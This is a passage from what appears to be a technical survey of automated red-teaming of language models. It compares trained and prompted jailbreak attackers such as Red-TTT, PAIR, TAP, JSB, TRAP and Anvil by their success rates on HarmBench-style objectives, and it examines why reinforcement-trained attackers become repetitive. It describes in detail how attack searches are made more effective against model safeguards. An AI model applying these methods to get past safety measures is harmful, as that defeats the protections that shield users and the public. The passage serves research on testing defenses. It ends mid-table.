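Real targets show the same diminishing returns. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, 46% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. With 1,000 replies per request, this rose only to 65%. So an untrained attacker can catch up with a trained one quickly on some objectives and not at all on others, and only testing it on an objective shows which is the case.

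### An attacker that learns during the attack

*Red-TTT* reports the most direct test of learning against repeated sampling. Its attacker makes a batch of attempts at one objective, scores the target's replies, and adjusts a small set of added weights before the next batch. It stops after 120 attempts and discards the added weights before the next objective. The control is the same attacker making 120 attempts with its weights frozen. Both start each objective from the same point, and the attempts Red-TTT learns from count toward its 120.

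The researchers ran this comparison from three starting points, all built on Qwen2.5-7B, against four targets, which makes 12 configurations. The zero-shot attacker just follows an instruction to write an attack. ReNeLLM, an earlier method that needs no training, has the model reword the request in randomly chosen ways and places it in one of a few fixed scenarios. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker other researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning. The figures below are shares of the 200 standard HarmBench objectives. In every column except "One attempt", the attacker gets up to 120 attempts at each objective.

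| Target | Starting attacker | One attempt | Best of 120 | Red-TTT | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | 7.5% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ReNeLLM | 12.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreak-R1 | 6.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | Zero-shot | 1.0% | 27.5% | 47.5% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | ReNeLLM | 4.0% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
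| GPT-oss-20B | Jailbreak-R1 | 5.0% | 47.0% | 70.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Zero-shot | 8.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | ReNeLLM | 15.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Jailbreak-R1 | 15.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zero-shot | 5.5% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReNeLLM | 8.5% | 56.0% | 70.5% | 22.0% | 15.0% |
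| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jailbreak-R1 | 14.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 21.0% |

On average, the frozen attackers succeeded on 55.9% of objectives and Red-TTT on 72.4%. Red-TTT did better in all 12 configurations, by between 9 and 23 points, so learning helped beyond making the same number of attempts. A second judge found smaller gains but no reversals. With only one attempt, the frozen attackers succeeded on 8.5% of objectives on average, so going from one attempt to 120 added about 47 points, and learning added another 16.5.

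Red-TTT succeeded on 23% to 69% of the objectives that the frozen attacker had missed. The lowest figure was for the zero-shot attacker against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the highest for Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these successes must be luck, because a second run of the frozen attacker would also have succeeded on a few objectives that the first run missed. In the one configuration where the researchers plotted both attackers on the missed objectives, the frozen attacker's curve flattened while Red-TTT's kept rising.

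To estimate how many extra attempts would make up for the lack of learning, the researchers let the frozen zero-shot attacker make 2,048 attempts at each objective against Llama 3 8B. It needed about 17 times as many attempts as Red-TTT to reach the same success rate. The researchers give this estimate for that configuration only, and it is rough even there. Seventeen times Red-TTT's 120 attempts is 2,040, almost the end of the run, when the frozen attacker's success rate was rising slowly. A few points' error in Red-TTT's 66.0% would therefore change the multiple a great deal, and with 200 objectives an error of six or seven points is possible.

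Red-TTT and the frozen attacker made the same number of attempts, but Red-TTT made more calls to the target. Part of Red-TTT's score comes from asking the target to grade its own reply, so 120 attempts can take 240 calls. The extra calls probably don't explain much of the result, since the frozen attacker needed a 17-fold increase in attempts, and doubling them would have fallen far short.

Some of the attacker's gain comes from no longer refusing its own instructions, which has little to do with the target's weaknesses. In both of the objectives the paper describes in detail, the attacker refused at first, and in one of them its best-scoring attempts were refusals for several batches before it wrote a usable prompt. Fewer refusals can't account for the whole gain, however, because Jailbreak-R1 had already been trained as an attacker and still improved by 12.5 to 23 points.

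### Standard GRPO gained almost nothing

GRPO encourages every above-average attempt, whereas Red-TTT gives most of the credit to the few highest-scoring ones, and increasingly so as the attack goes on. It does this because a tester who needs one success gains nothing from a better average. When the researchers replaced Red-TTT's weighting with GRPO's, the zero-shot attacker's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 66.0% to 50.0%, which was two objectives out of 200 more than the frozen attacker's 49.0%.

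Most other changes lowered success by a similar amount. Removing the HarmBench classifier's score from the reward reduced it to 46.0%, as did stopping the system from reusing its best earlier attempts. Reusing more of them than usual gave 56.0%. Dividing the 120 attempts into three large batches gave 46.0%, and dividing them into thirty small ones gave 50.0%. Removing a minor reward for replies that engaged with the request at all gave 54.0%.

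Learning within 120 attempts therefore seems to work only when several choices are right together. The gains in the other 11 configurations reduce the concern that the researchers tuned those choices to this one. The GRPO result is also weak evidence about attackers trained beforehand, because they learn from thousands of attempts or more, which gives small average improvements time to add up.

When an input filter protected Llama 3 8B throughout the attack, the frozen attacker's success rate fell by 14 to 19 points, depending on the filter, but Red-TTT stayed 12.5 to 13.5 points ahead. Red-TTT's prompts were much less useful against other targets. Those written for Llama 3 8B worked on 29.0% of objectives against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 24.5% for the frozen attacker's prompts. Against GPT-oss-20B, both sets worked on 7.5%. Among prompts written for GPT-oss-20B, Red-TTT's did somewhat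 better against GPT-4.1-mini, at 25.5% compared with 19.0% for the frozen attacker's.

### What earlier training added

The table also compares Jailbreak-R1, which was trained in advance, with an untrained, zero-shot attacker given the same number of attempts. With one attempt against Llama 3 8B, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 6.0% of objectives and the zero-shot attacker on 7.5%. The difference was only three objectives, so training had no visible benefit against this target. Against the other three targets, Jailbreak-R1 led by 4 to 8.5 percentage points.

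With 120 attempts, Jailbreak-R1 led against all four, by 15.5 to 31.5 points. Slingshot's results suggested that training mainly makes an attacker more reliable on tasks it can already do, but here the trained attacker's lead grew with the number of attempts. The zero-shot attacker succeeded on 7.5% of attempts on average. By the Pass@k formula, a 7.5% chance on every objective would have brought it to nearly 100% within 120 attempts. It reached only 49.0%, so its chances must have been concentrated on a limited set of objectives. Jailbreak-R1 had a slightly lower average but reached 64.5%, so its chances must have been spread across more objectives. This fits its training, which rewarded variety as well as success.

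Some of Jailbreak-R1's lead could come from differences other than training, though. It has its own instructions and reasons about a strategy before writing each prompt, while the zero-shot attacker writes the prompt straight away.

With frozen weights and 120 attempts, ReNeLLM beat the trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, by 12.5 points against Llama 3 8B, 7 against GPT-oss-20B and 10.5 against GPT-4.1-mini, but trailed it by 2.5 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across the four targets, the zero-shot attacker averaged 38.1% with frozen weights and 57.3% when it learned during the attack, compared with 61.4% for Jailbreak-R1 and 68.3% for ReNeLLM. Rewriting rules designed by people and applied at random by an untrained model thus produced better average results than either kind of training applied to a bare instruction. Combining the rules with training gave the best averages, with Red-TTT reaching 80.9%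 when it started from ReNeLLM.

A weak baseline can also make a method look better than it is. On Llama 3 8B, Red-TTT scored 77.0%, compared with 44.5% for the best of seven existing jailbreak methods. The 77.0% matches the result for Red-TTT when it started from Jailbreak-R1. The frozen version of that attacker scored 64.5%, so sampling alone beat all seven methods. The paper applied the same success criterion to every method, but the methods may not have had the same number of attempts.

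### Why did PAIR and TAP do so badly?

In the Red-TTT study, blind sampling averaged 55.9%, compared with 13.8% for PAIR and 14.7% for TAP, even though PAIR and TAP use each reply to revise the next prompt. In four of the 12 configurations, at least one of these two methods did worse with 120 attempts than the starting attacker did with one.

PAIR and TAP score low here partly because the attacker model is small. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker is more capable relative to its target, so a 7-billion-parameter attacker should do badly against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Llama 3 8B is closer to the attacker in ability, but they found it unusually robust for its capability, possibly because its developer trained it against attacks, so we would expect low scores against it too.

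But the same 7B model also produced the 55.9%, so a weak attacker can explain why PAIR did badly but not why it did worse than sampling. Revising a prompt may be harder than writing one. The attacker has to read a growing record of failures, work out what went wrong and try something different, and a small model may just produce variations on its first idea. Wallace and colleagues found that refining attempts in sequence beat independent attempts, but they used a different attacker, so the value of feedback may depend on the attacker.

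Beyer and colleagues suspected that methods like PAIR owe their success more to repeated sampling than to better prompts. They drew 50 replies to the prompt from each step of an attack and compared its success with that of the first prompt. Of the methods they tested, only GCG, which uses the target's internal workings to search for strings of characters, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on their first prompts. PAIR's revisions helped only a little, and each took about as much computation as drawing 35 more replies from the target. Giving PAIR and blind sampling the same number of attempts therefore favors PAIR if the aim is to compare them at equal computation.

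The choice of which prompt to count may also have affected the results. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with different judges guiding the attack. The judge made almost no difference when any of the 25 prompts could count as a success, but better judges gave higher success rates when only the prompt the judge rated highest counted. The Red-TTT study scores one final prompt per objective. If PAIR submitted the prompt its own judge rated highest, while the frozen attacker submitted one that the HarmBench classifier had already accepted, PAIR could have found working prompts and failed to submit them.

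Refusals are another possible explanation. Panfilov's group removed their attackers' refusals before testing PAIR and TAP, but the attacker in the Red-TTT study sometimes refused its instructions. The results are good evidence that feedback in the prompt can fail with a small, ordinary model, but much weaker evidence that it fails in general.

### Counting the attempts made in training

Red-TTT's 120 attempts include the ones it learns from, but Jailbreak-R1 and Slingshot had already made many attempts before testing began. A comparison that matches only the number of attempts made in testing leaves out those earlier attempts.

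Slingshot's training took 117,760 conversations with the target. The same number of conversations would have given the untrained attacker about 2,870 attempts at each of the 41 test tasks. At a success rate of 1.7%, it would almost certainly have solved them all. Training would therefore have been a waste for someone who cared only about those 41 tasks and paid the same for every conversation.

Training is worthwhile if the attacker will be used on enough objectives afterwards. Suppose that a tester tries each objective until one attempt succeeds, that all objectives are equally hard, that a training conversation takes the same resources as a test attempt, and that the trained attacker always succeeds in 67% of attempts. The trained attacker then needs an average of 1.5 attempts per objective. The untrained attacker needs 1/p, where p is its success rate. At Slingshot's starting rate, that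 is 59 attempts, so training saves about 57 attempts per objective and makes up for the training conversations after roughly 2,050 objectives. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates.

| Untrained success rate per attempt | Untrained attempts per success | Objectives needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 33,600 |
| 1.7% | 59 | 2,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 118 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 12 |

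On these assumptions, training is worthwhile against a strong target but not against a weak one. The bottom rows are the least realistic, however, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little reward to learn from, so its training would probably take more conversations or fail. The assumption of equal difficulty also favours training, since Slingshot apparently never solved eight of its 41 tasks. The 117,760 conversations exclude the 57,500 that the researchers used to choose the tasks. Including those raises the break-even point from about 2,050 objectives to about 3,060.

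Assuming that all queries are equally costly, by contrast, favors the untrained attacker. Nellessen and Kachman trained against an open model on their own hardware, using 156 GPU-hours, whereas a tester attacking a commercial model may have to pay for each query or stay within a query limit. Slingshot succeeded in 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 without any training queries to that model. If only queries to the final target count, a trained attacker that transfers to it is ahead from its first success.

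Repeated testing also spreads the effort of training the attacker over more tasks. The full Slingshot benchmark has 575 tasks. If they were all as hard as the test tasks, a developer who ran the benchmark on four successive versions of a model would pass the 2,050-task mark during the fourth run, provided the attacker still worked by then.

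## Can better prompting close the gap?

Most of the untrained attackers so far have been small models working from short instructions, which makes them easy to beat. A tester who preferred prompting to training could give the attacker better feedback, keep a record of what has worked, switch to a far more capable model, or let an agent run the whole search. Some systems like this have reported success rates of around 90%, about as high as those of the best trained attackers, though mostly against different targets.

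### Feedback that separates one failure from another

A PAIR attacker gets the target's reply and a single score, and has to work out for itself what went wrong. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, break the score into parts. Their system, the Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), uses a judging model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing out an opinion. The main score is

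m = P × S

where P is the probability that the target engaged with the request and S, from 0 to 1, is how specific its answer was. If the lemon chatbot refuses outright, P is close to zero and so is m. If it answers "a citrus fruit", P might be 0.9 and S only 0.3, for a score of 0.27. The attacker then knows that the chatbot is willing to talk but is being vague. JSB keeps refining an attempt that is making progress and changes strategy when one stalls. The attacker's weights never change.

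Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers strategies and stores them for reuse. Every method used the same attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, and could send ten queries per objective. The figures are shares of objectives, with 100 objectives in each dataset.

| Method | Five open models, AdvBench | Five open models, MaliciousInstruct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
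|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58.8% | 78.8% | 22% | 39% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 72.2% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 87.0% | 62% | 67% | 15% |
| JSB | 84.4% | 95.2% | 66% | 78% | 19% |

JSB averages 89.8% over the ten open-model settings, but all five models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Over the three closed models, all lightweight versions, it averages 54.3%. JSB came first in all 13 settings, so its lead is probably real, although against Gemini and Claude the lead is only four objectives in a hundred. With forty queries instead of ten, JSB's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 31% and TAP's to 25%. The main experiments don't vary the feedback alone, so the lead could also come from JSB's strategies or from the way it restarts stalled attempts.

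In some cases, the choice of attacker model mattered more than the choice of method. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with an older attacker model, Vicuna 13B, TAP's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, while JSB's fell only from 86% to 78%. The attacker model may also help explain TAP's poor results in the Red-TTT study, where TAP used a 7B attacker and 120 attempts and succeeded on at most 39.0% of objectives against GPT-4.1-mini. In Tan and colleagues' study, TAP reached 67% against the same target with Mixtral and ten queries. The two studies took their objectives from different benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a trained attacker that easily beats TAP with one attacker model might not beat TAP with another.

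Some kind of feedback seems to matter against current frontier models too. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Most of the successes came from methods that adapt to the target's replies, while fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked.

Tan and colleagues also tried their judge as a defense, blocking any reply with a score of 0.5 or more. This cut JSB's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 86% to 1%, while Llama Guard, an existing filter, cut it to 28% when checking replies. The result overstates the new filter's effectiveness. JSB stops once a reply scores 0.7, so the filter necessarily blocks nearly all its successes. The score also depends on the attacker's original request, which a filter in real use would not have. But the filter also cut the success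 rates of the other three methods to between 1% and 4%, and those methods had not used Jev to guide their attacks.

### Learning to choose while the writer stays fixed

A *bandit* algorithm, named after slot machines, chooses repeatedly among options and shifts towards those that have paid off. JSB switches strategies by fixed rules, so it is a bandit mostly in name. *TRAP* uses a real one. Each option has a preference H, and the probability of choosing option a is

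π(a) = e^H(a) / (the sum of e^H over all the options)

After an attempt with reward R, the chosen option's preference rises by α(R − b)(1 − π(a)), where π(a) is the probability of choosing that option, b is a running average of past rewards, and α sets the step size. Every other option's preference falls by α(R − b) times its own probability.

Suppose TRAP can attack the lemon chatbot with baking questions or riddles, and its preferences for both start at zero, so it has a 50% chance of choosing either. It tries a baking question and earns a reward one point above average. With α = 0.2, the preference for baking questions rises to 0.1 and the preference for riddles falls to −0.1, so the chance of another baking question rises to 55%. If the reward is below average, the same formula makes baking questions less likely.

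GRPO works on the same principle, but it changes the weights of the model that writes the prompt, whereas TRAP changes only a table of preferences over its 164 strategies. The 7B Qwen model that helps with the wording stays unchanged. The paper accurately describes TRAP as reinforcement learning, since the method learns these preferences even though it doesn't train a language model.

| Target | TRAP | Best of four other methods |
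|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.9% | 25.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are shares of 520 AdvBench objectives, with up to ten attempts by TRAP at each. The other methods (AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack, which applies one fixed transformation to the text) ran with their original settings, so the methods didn't all use the same number of queries. TRAP also had the advantage of carrying its preferences from one objective to the next, which PAIR and TAP don't do. The judge that scored the results had also supplied the rewards, and the ranking of the methods changed under other judges.

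It is hard to tell how much of TRAP's success comes from learning. The researchers tested whether it helps to arrange the strategies in a tree, so that related ones share credit. Out of 52 objectives, the version with the tree achieved one more than the version without it against each of four targets, four more against Qwen3 235B, and two fewer against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But both versions learned from rewards, and the researchers did not include the obvious control, a version that picked strategies at random and kept the rest of the system the same.

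A system from Capital One comes closer to that test. As Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports, the bank's researchers started from WildTeaming, a method that instructs an attacker model with random combinations of harmful requests and known tactics. They kept the requests and tactics but replaced the random choice with a small neural network of about 2,200 parameters, which predicts the combinations most likely to work. Over 10,000 trials, this more than doubled the success rate against each of three open models. The network also worked against a model it hadn't been trained on. A very small amount of learning can therefore make a large difference, even when it happens entirely outside the model that writes the attacks. However, each run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 GPU-hours.

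SRTJ, a system by Li and colleagues, learns without numerical training. It stores rules from successful attacks, excludes combinations of rules that have already failed on the current objective, and shows the attacker a written analysis of its failures, so it uses some of the evidence that an ordinary few-shot prompt leaves out. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 94.0% of objectives against GPT-3.5, 90.5% against GPT-4o, 92.0% against Llama 3 70B and 75.0% against Llama 3 8B, an average of 87.9%. Success generally rose over the first four rounds of collecting rules and then levelled off.

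The best of the other methods, a conversational attack called ActorBreaker, averaged 81.9% and did better than SRTJ against Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from an earlier paper, and those methods may not have used an attacker as capable as SRTJ's, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some of SRTJ's lead may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1 rather than from the rules.

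Unlike a trained attacker, these systems don't change the weights of the model that writes the prompts. They can learn that baking questions work better than riddles, but the model gets better at writing baking questions only by following better instructions or examples. If it can't turn any of the available strategies into a working prompt, choosing well among them won't help. This could explain TRAP's results against GPT-OSS 120B. Red-TTT, which does update its attacker's weights, often succeeded against the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, but it had 120 attempts at each objective, and the larger model may be harder to break.

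### More capable attackers

Swapping in a more capable model is the simplest way to strengthen a prompted attacker. Panfilov and colleagues, whose 22 attackers did better the higher they scored on the MMLU-Pro test, also worked out how success depends on the gap between attacker and target. They converted scores and success rates to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a straight line for each target:

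logit(ASR) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 50 HarmBench objectives on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded, using the best of four prompting methods. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The following predictions use the median values across most of the targets, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

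| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |

The more capable attacker succeeds about six times as often against the strong target in the last two rows, even though it was not trained as an attacker. A baseline that uses a small model is therefore weak evidence of what prompting can do in general.

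Individual targets can be far from the median, as Llama 3 8B and three Llama 2 models were. The general test scores are only a proxy for skill at attacking. Success correlated more closely with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with the scientific and technical parts, which led Panfilov and colleagues to speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion. They also used the median line to forecast how well human testers will do, treating a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. Against a target scoring 95%, the formula gives a success rate of 11%. This forecast assumes that a person attacks about as well as a model with the same test score, but nobody has shown this.

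Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training could lift a weak model above the line, but note that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. In AdvGRPO, training improved Qwen2.5-7B's single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 by as much as the median slope would predict if an untrained attacker's MMLU-Pro score rose from about 45% to 69%. This is a rough conversion because the two studies counted attempts differently and Panfilov's group gave every target an extra safety instruction. A survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), also describes attackers of only 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded against much larger models.

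### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and no further guidance. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, trying to get answers to 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

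The headline success rate of 97.14% in Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 preprint means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded at least once across 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each conversation had ten replies, so each request had up to 360 chances. The rates for individual attackers were 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87.14% for Grok 3 Mini, 71.43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. These rates also appear to pool all nine targets, because their confidence intervals fit a sample of 70, not 630. Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies got the highest score, depending on the topic.

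Success rates varied widely by target. Pooled over the four attackers, 90% of the requests succeeded against DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% against GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two requests, against Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.28% of them, so the conversations raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

Qwen3 235B, a large and capable model, failed in some of the same ways as the small untrained attackers. It told its targets what it was planning, despite instructions not to, and sometimes abandoned its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to refuse to continue once it recognized that it had succeeded. General capability evidently doesn't remove a model's assistant habits, which attacker training corrects.

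To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. Only four of the 900 replies it drew got the highest score. They conclude that reasoning is essential, which is a strong claim to base on one model and a random subset of the requests. The comparison also makes it harder to separate the effects of prompting and training. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model as V3, largely by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming. R1 wasn't trained as an attacker, so it counts as a prompted attacker, but reinforcement learning may well be why it attacks so much better than V3.

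The researchers tested a simple defense by adding a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With the reminder, only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 drew a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less helpful to ordinary users.

### Agents that run the search

In all these systems, people designed the search and a model filled in the prompts. An agent can also take over the design, deciding what to try, reading the results and changing its plan. Developers have begun to use such agents to test their own safeguards. As an earlier step toward this, the American and British government institutes that test AI models built systems that improve attacks automatically. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, one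 of these systems turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one that worked across many requests, and Anthropic used the stronger jailbreak to improve its defenses.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system built on its model Claude, as searching for jailbreaks autonomously and designing better safeguards. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives the main results. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and tied in the other. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. It found a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

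The human results give some idea of how hard these targets are. In one bounty program for a biosecurity filter, testers spent 430 hours in total over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), which appears to describe the same system, reports that Anthropic's system needed 48 hours.

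This result is impressive, and it matters more to a defender than another high score against Llama 3 8B. But it doesn't settle how prompting compares with training, because the reported comparisons are with people. The ratio of 435 to 102,200 requests is also based on a single discovery. Luck strongly affects how long a first success takes, although only a great deal of it would explain a 235-fold difference.

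### No test on equal terms

None of these systems was compared with an attacker whose weights were trained by reinforcement learning. JSB and TRAP were compared with other search methods, SRTJ with published figures for existing jailbreaks, and Anvil with people. Panfilov and colleagues ran only prompting methods, and Hagendorff and colleagues say they made no comparison with earlier methods. OpenAI has compared its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with a prompted GPT-5.5, but that doesn't show how GPT-Red would perform against a system like JSB or TRAP.

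Success rates from different papers don't show which method is better, because the test conditions differ. On HarmBench objectives against GPT-4o, SRTJ succeeded 90.5% of the time and the trained attacker SEMA 76.7%. But SRTJ used DeepSeek-R1, made repeated attempts and built up its rules over several rounds, while SEMA used an 8-billion-parameter model and had one attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, JSB reached 78% and SEMA 79.8%, but they were tested on different benchmarks and JSB had ten queries.

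The Red-TTT study is still the closest thing to a fair test. In it, ReNeLLM's handmade rules beat the trained Jailbreak-R1 against most targets, but learning during the attack improved ReNeLLM's results further, so training still added something to better prompting. To test whether the same holds for the stronger systems, someone would have to take one capable model, train a copy of it as an attacker, and run both versions inside a search like JSB's or TRAP's, counting the queries used in training as well as in the test.

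## Why do trained attackers repeat themselves?

A success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses an attacker has found. Suppose two attackers each send 100 prompts to the chatbot that must never say "lemon", and each succeeds 80 times. The first attacker's successes are all rewordings of the drizzle-cake question. The second has 20 successes each with baking questions, translations from French, rhymes and crossword clues. If the developer fixes only the chatbot's weakness for baking questions, the first attacker's success rate falls to zero and the second's falls to 60%.

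An outsider who only wants the forbidden answer may prefer the first attacker, since one reliable trick is enough. A developer learns more from the second, because the first attacker's 80 successes all lead to the same fix. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first kind. In 2022, for example, the attacker trained by Perez and colleagues kept asking the chatbot about being invisible.

### Why the reward favours repetition

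Suppose the baking question works 90% of the time and a crossword clue works 80% of the time. An attacker that asks the baking question with probability p, and otherwise gives the clue, has an expected success rate of

0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

This is highest at p = 1, so the best attacker by this standard never uses the clue, even though the clue works nearly as well and exposes a different weakness. If both worked equally well, every mixture would earn the same reward, so nothing would push the attacker towards using both. Whichever one it already used more often would also receive more reinforcement, so an accidental early lead could grow.

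Most training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which slows this down. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal attacker gives each prompt a probability proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × e^(r/β)

where r is the prompt's average reward. With β = 0.02, the 10-point advantage of the baking question multiplies its odds against the clue by e^5, or about 148. With β = 0.2, it multiplies them by only 1.6, so both survive. But the stronger penalty also protects prompts that fail. If only one in a thousand of the starting model's prompts worked, an attacker trained to this optimum with β = 0.2 would still fail about 87% of the time.

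Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues observed this trade-off in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). Raising the penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no setting they tried made them both varied and successful. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the attacker choose its words more randomly, added only a little variety.

Two recent studies by a Microsoft researcher track how an attacker's prompts become less varied during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker three times, rewarding only success. After each update, the attacker made eight attempts at each of 26 objectives, and Tava measured how much the eight differed in meaning. By the end of training, this variation had fallen by 37% to 39% across the three runs, while the share of objectives achieved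 on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The decline wasn't steady, and in two runs the variation grew by 41% and 66% before it shrank.

Tava's target was also learning to resist the attacks, so the attacker may have repeated itself because fewer attacks still worked. The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested this by freezing the target. The attacks became less varied sooner, keeping 50% of their spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target kept changing. Training the target seems to delay repetition by making earlier attacks stop working.

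The follow-up also found that, from the first batch, which the untrained attacker wrote, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. Attempts that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure. Some kinds of attack were therefore better from the start, and rewarding only success moved the attacker towards them. Tava ran each version only once and never changed the reward, so this explanation is well supported but not proven.

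### Paying the attacker for novelty

The obvious remedy is to reward attacks for being new. Hong and colleagues borrowed this idea from *curiosity-driven exploration*, which trains programs to seek out unfamiliar situations. They compared each prompt with every earlier one from the same training run, by word sequence and by meaning, and gave higher rewards to prompts that were less similar, so the reward for repeating a prompt shrank each time. They also added a bonus for random word choice, but it had little effect by itself.

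Their attacker, which had to draw toxic replies, was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, a very small model even then. They measured variety only among prompts whose replies passed a given toxicity score, so that failed prompts couldn't make an attacker look varied. The curious attacker produced more varied prompts than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and was at least as successful. It was more successful against two instruction-following models, perhaps because exploring helped it find attacks that the ordinary attacker missed.

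The curious attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from the safety-trained Llama 2 7B Chat, but the printed examples are less impressive. In one, the model replies that a career in medicine isn't realistic for the user, who is "a language model and not a human being". The classifier gives this confused and slightly rude reply a 94% chance of being toxic. An attacker rewarded for both novelty and a classifier's toxicity score can get a high reward by finding new ways to fool the classifier.

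### Different goals for the attacker

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) observed that a prompted model easily produces many different attacks that seldom work, while a trained model produces attacks that work but are nearly identical. They therefore used prompting to supply variety and training to make the attacks effective.

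First, a language model wrote thousands of goals, or extracted them from an existing collection of human attacks. For each goal, it also wrote a criterion that another model, the judge, could check. For the lemon chatbot, the goals might be to elicit "lemon", "cinnamon" and "nutmeg", and the first criterion would be "Does this reply contain the word lemon?" The judge's probability of answering yes became the reward for that goal. Because each goal had its own criterion, training didn't need a single classifier that could recognise every kind of failure. It could also include prompt injection, where the same reply can be a failure or not depending on what the user asked for.

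The attacker received one goal at a time, with an example attack that probably wouldn't work. The examples were all different, so part of the reward was for staying close to them, which encouraged variety. The attacker then made a series of attempts at the same goal, learning after each whether it had worked. From the second attempt on, it got a higher reward the more an attempt differed from the most similar earlier one. In one version, the researchers first removed differences explained by the goals from this comparison, so that only differences of style counted. They also penalised long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look original by adding irrelevant text. The final reward multiplied these parts together, so a low score on any one of them lowered the whole reward.

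The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts at each goal. A higher variety score means the attacks are less alike.

| Task | Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
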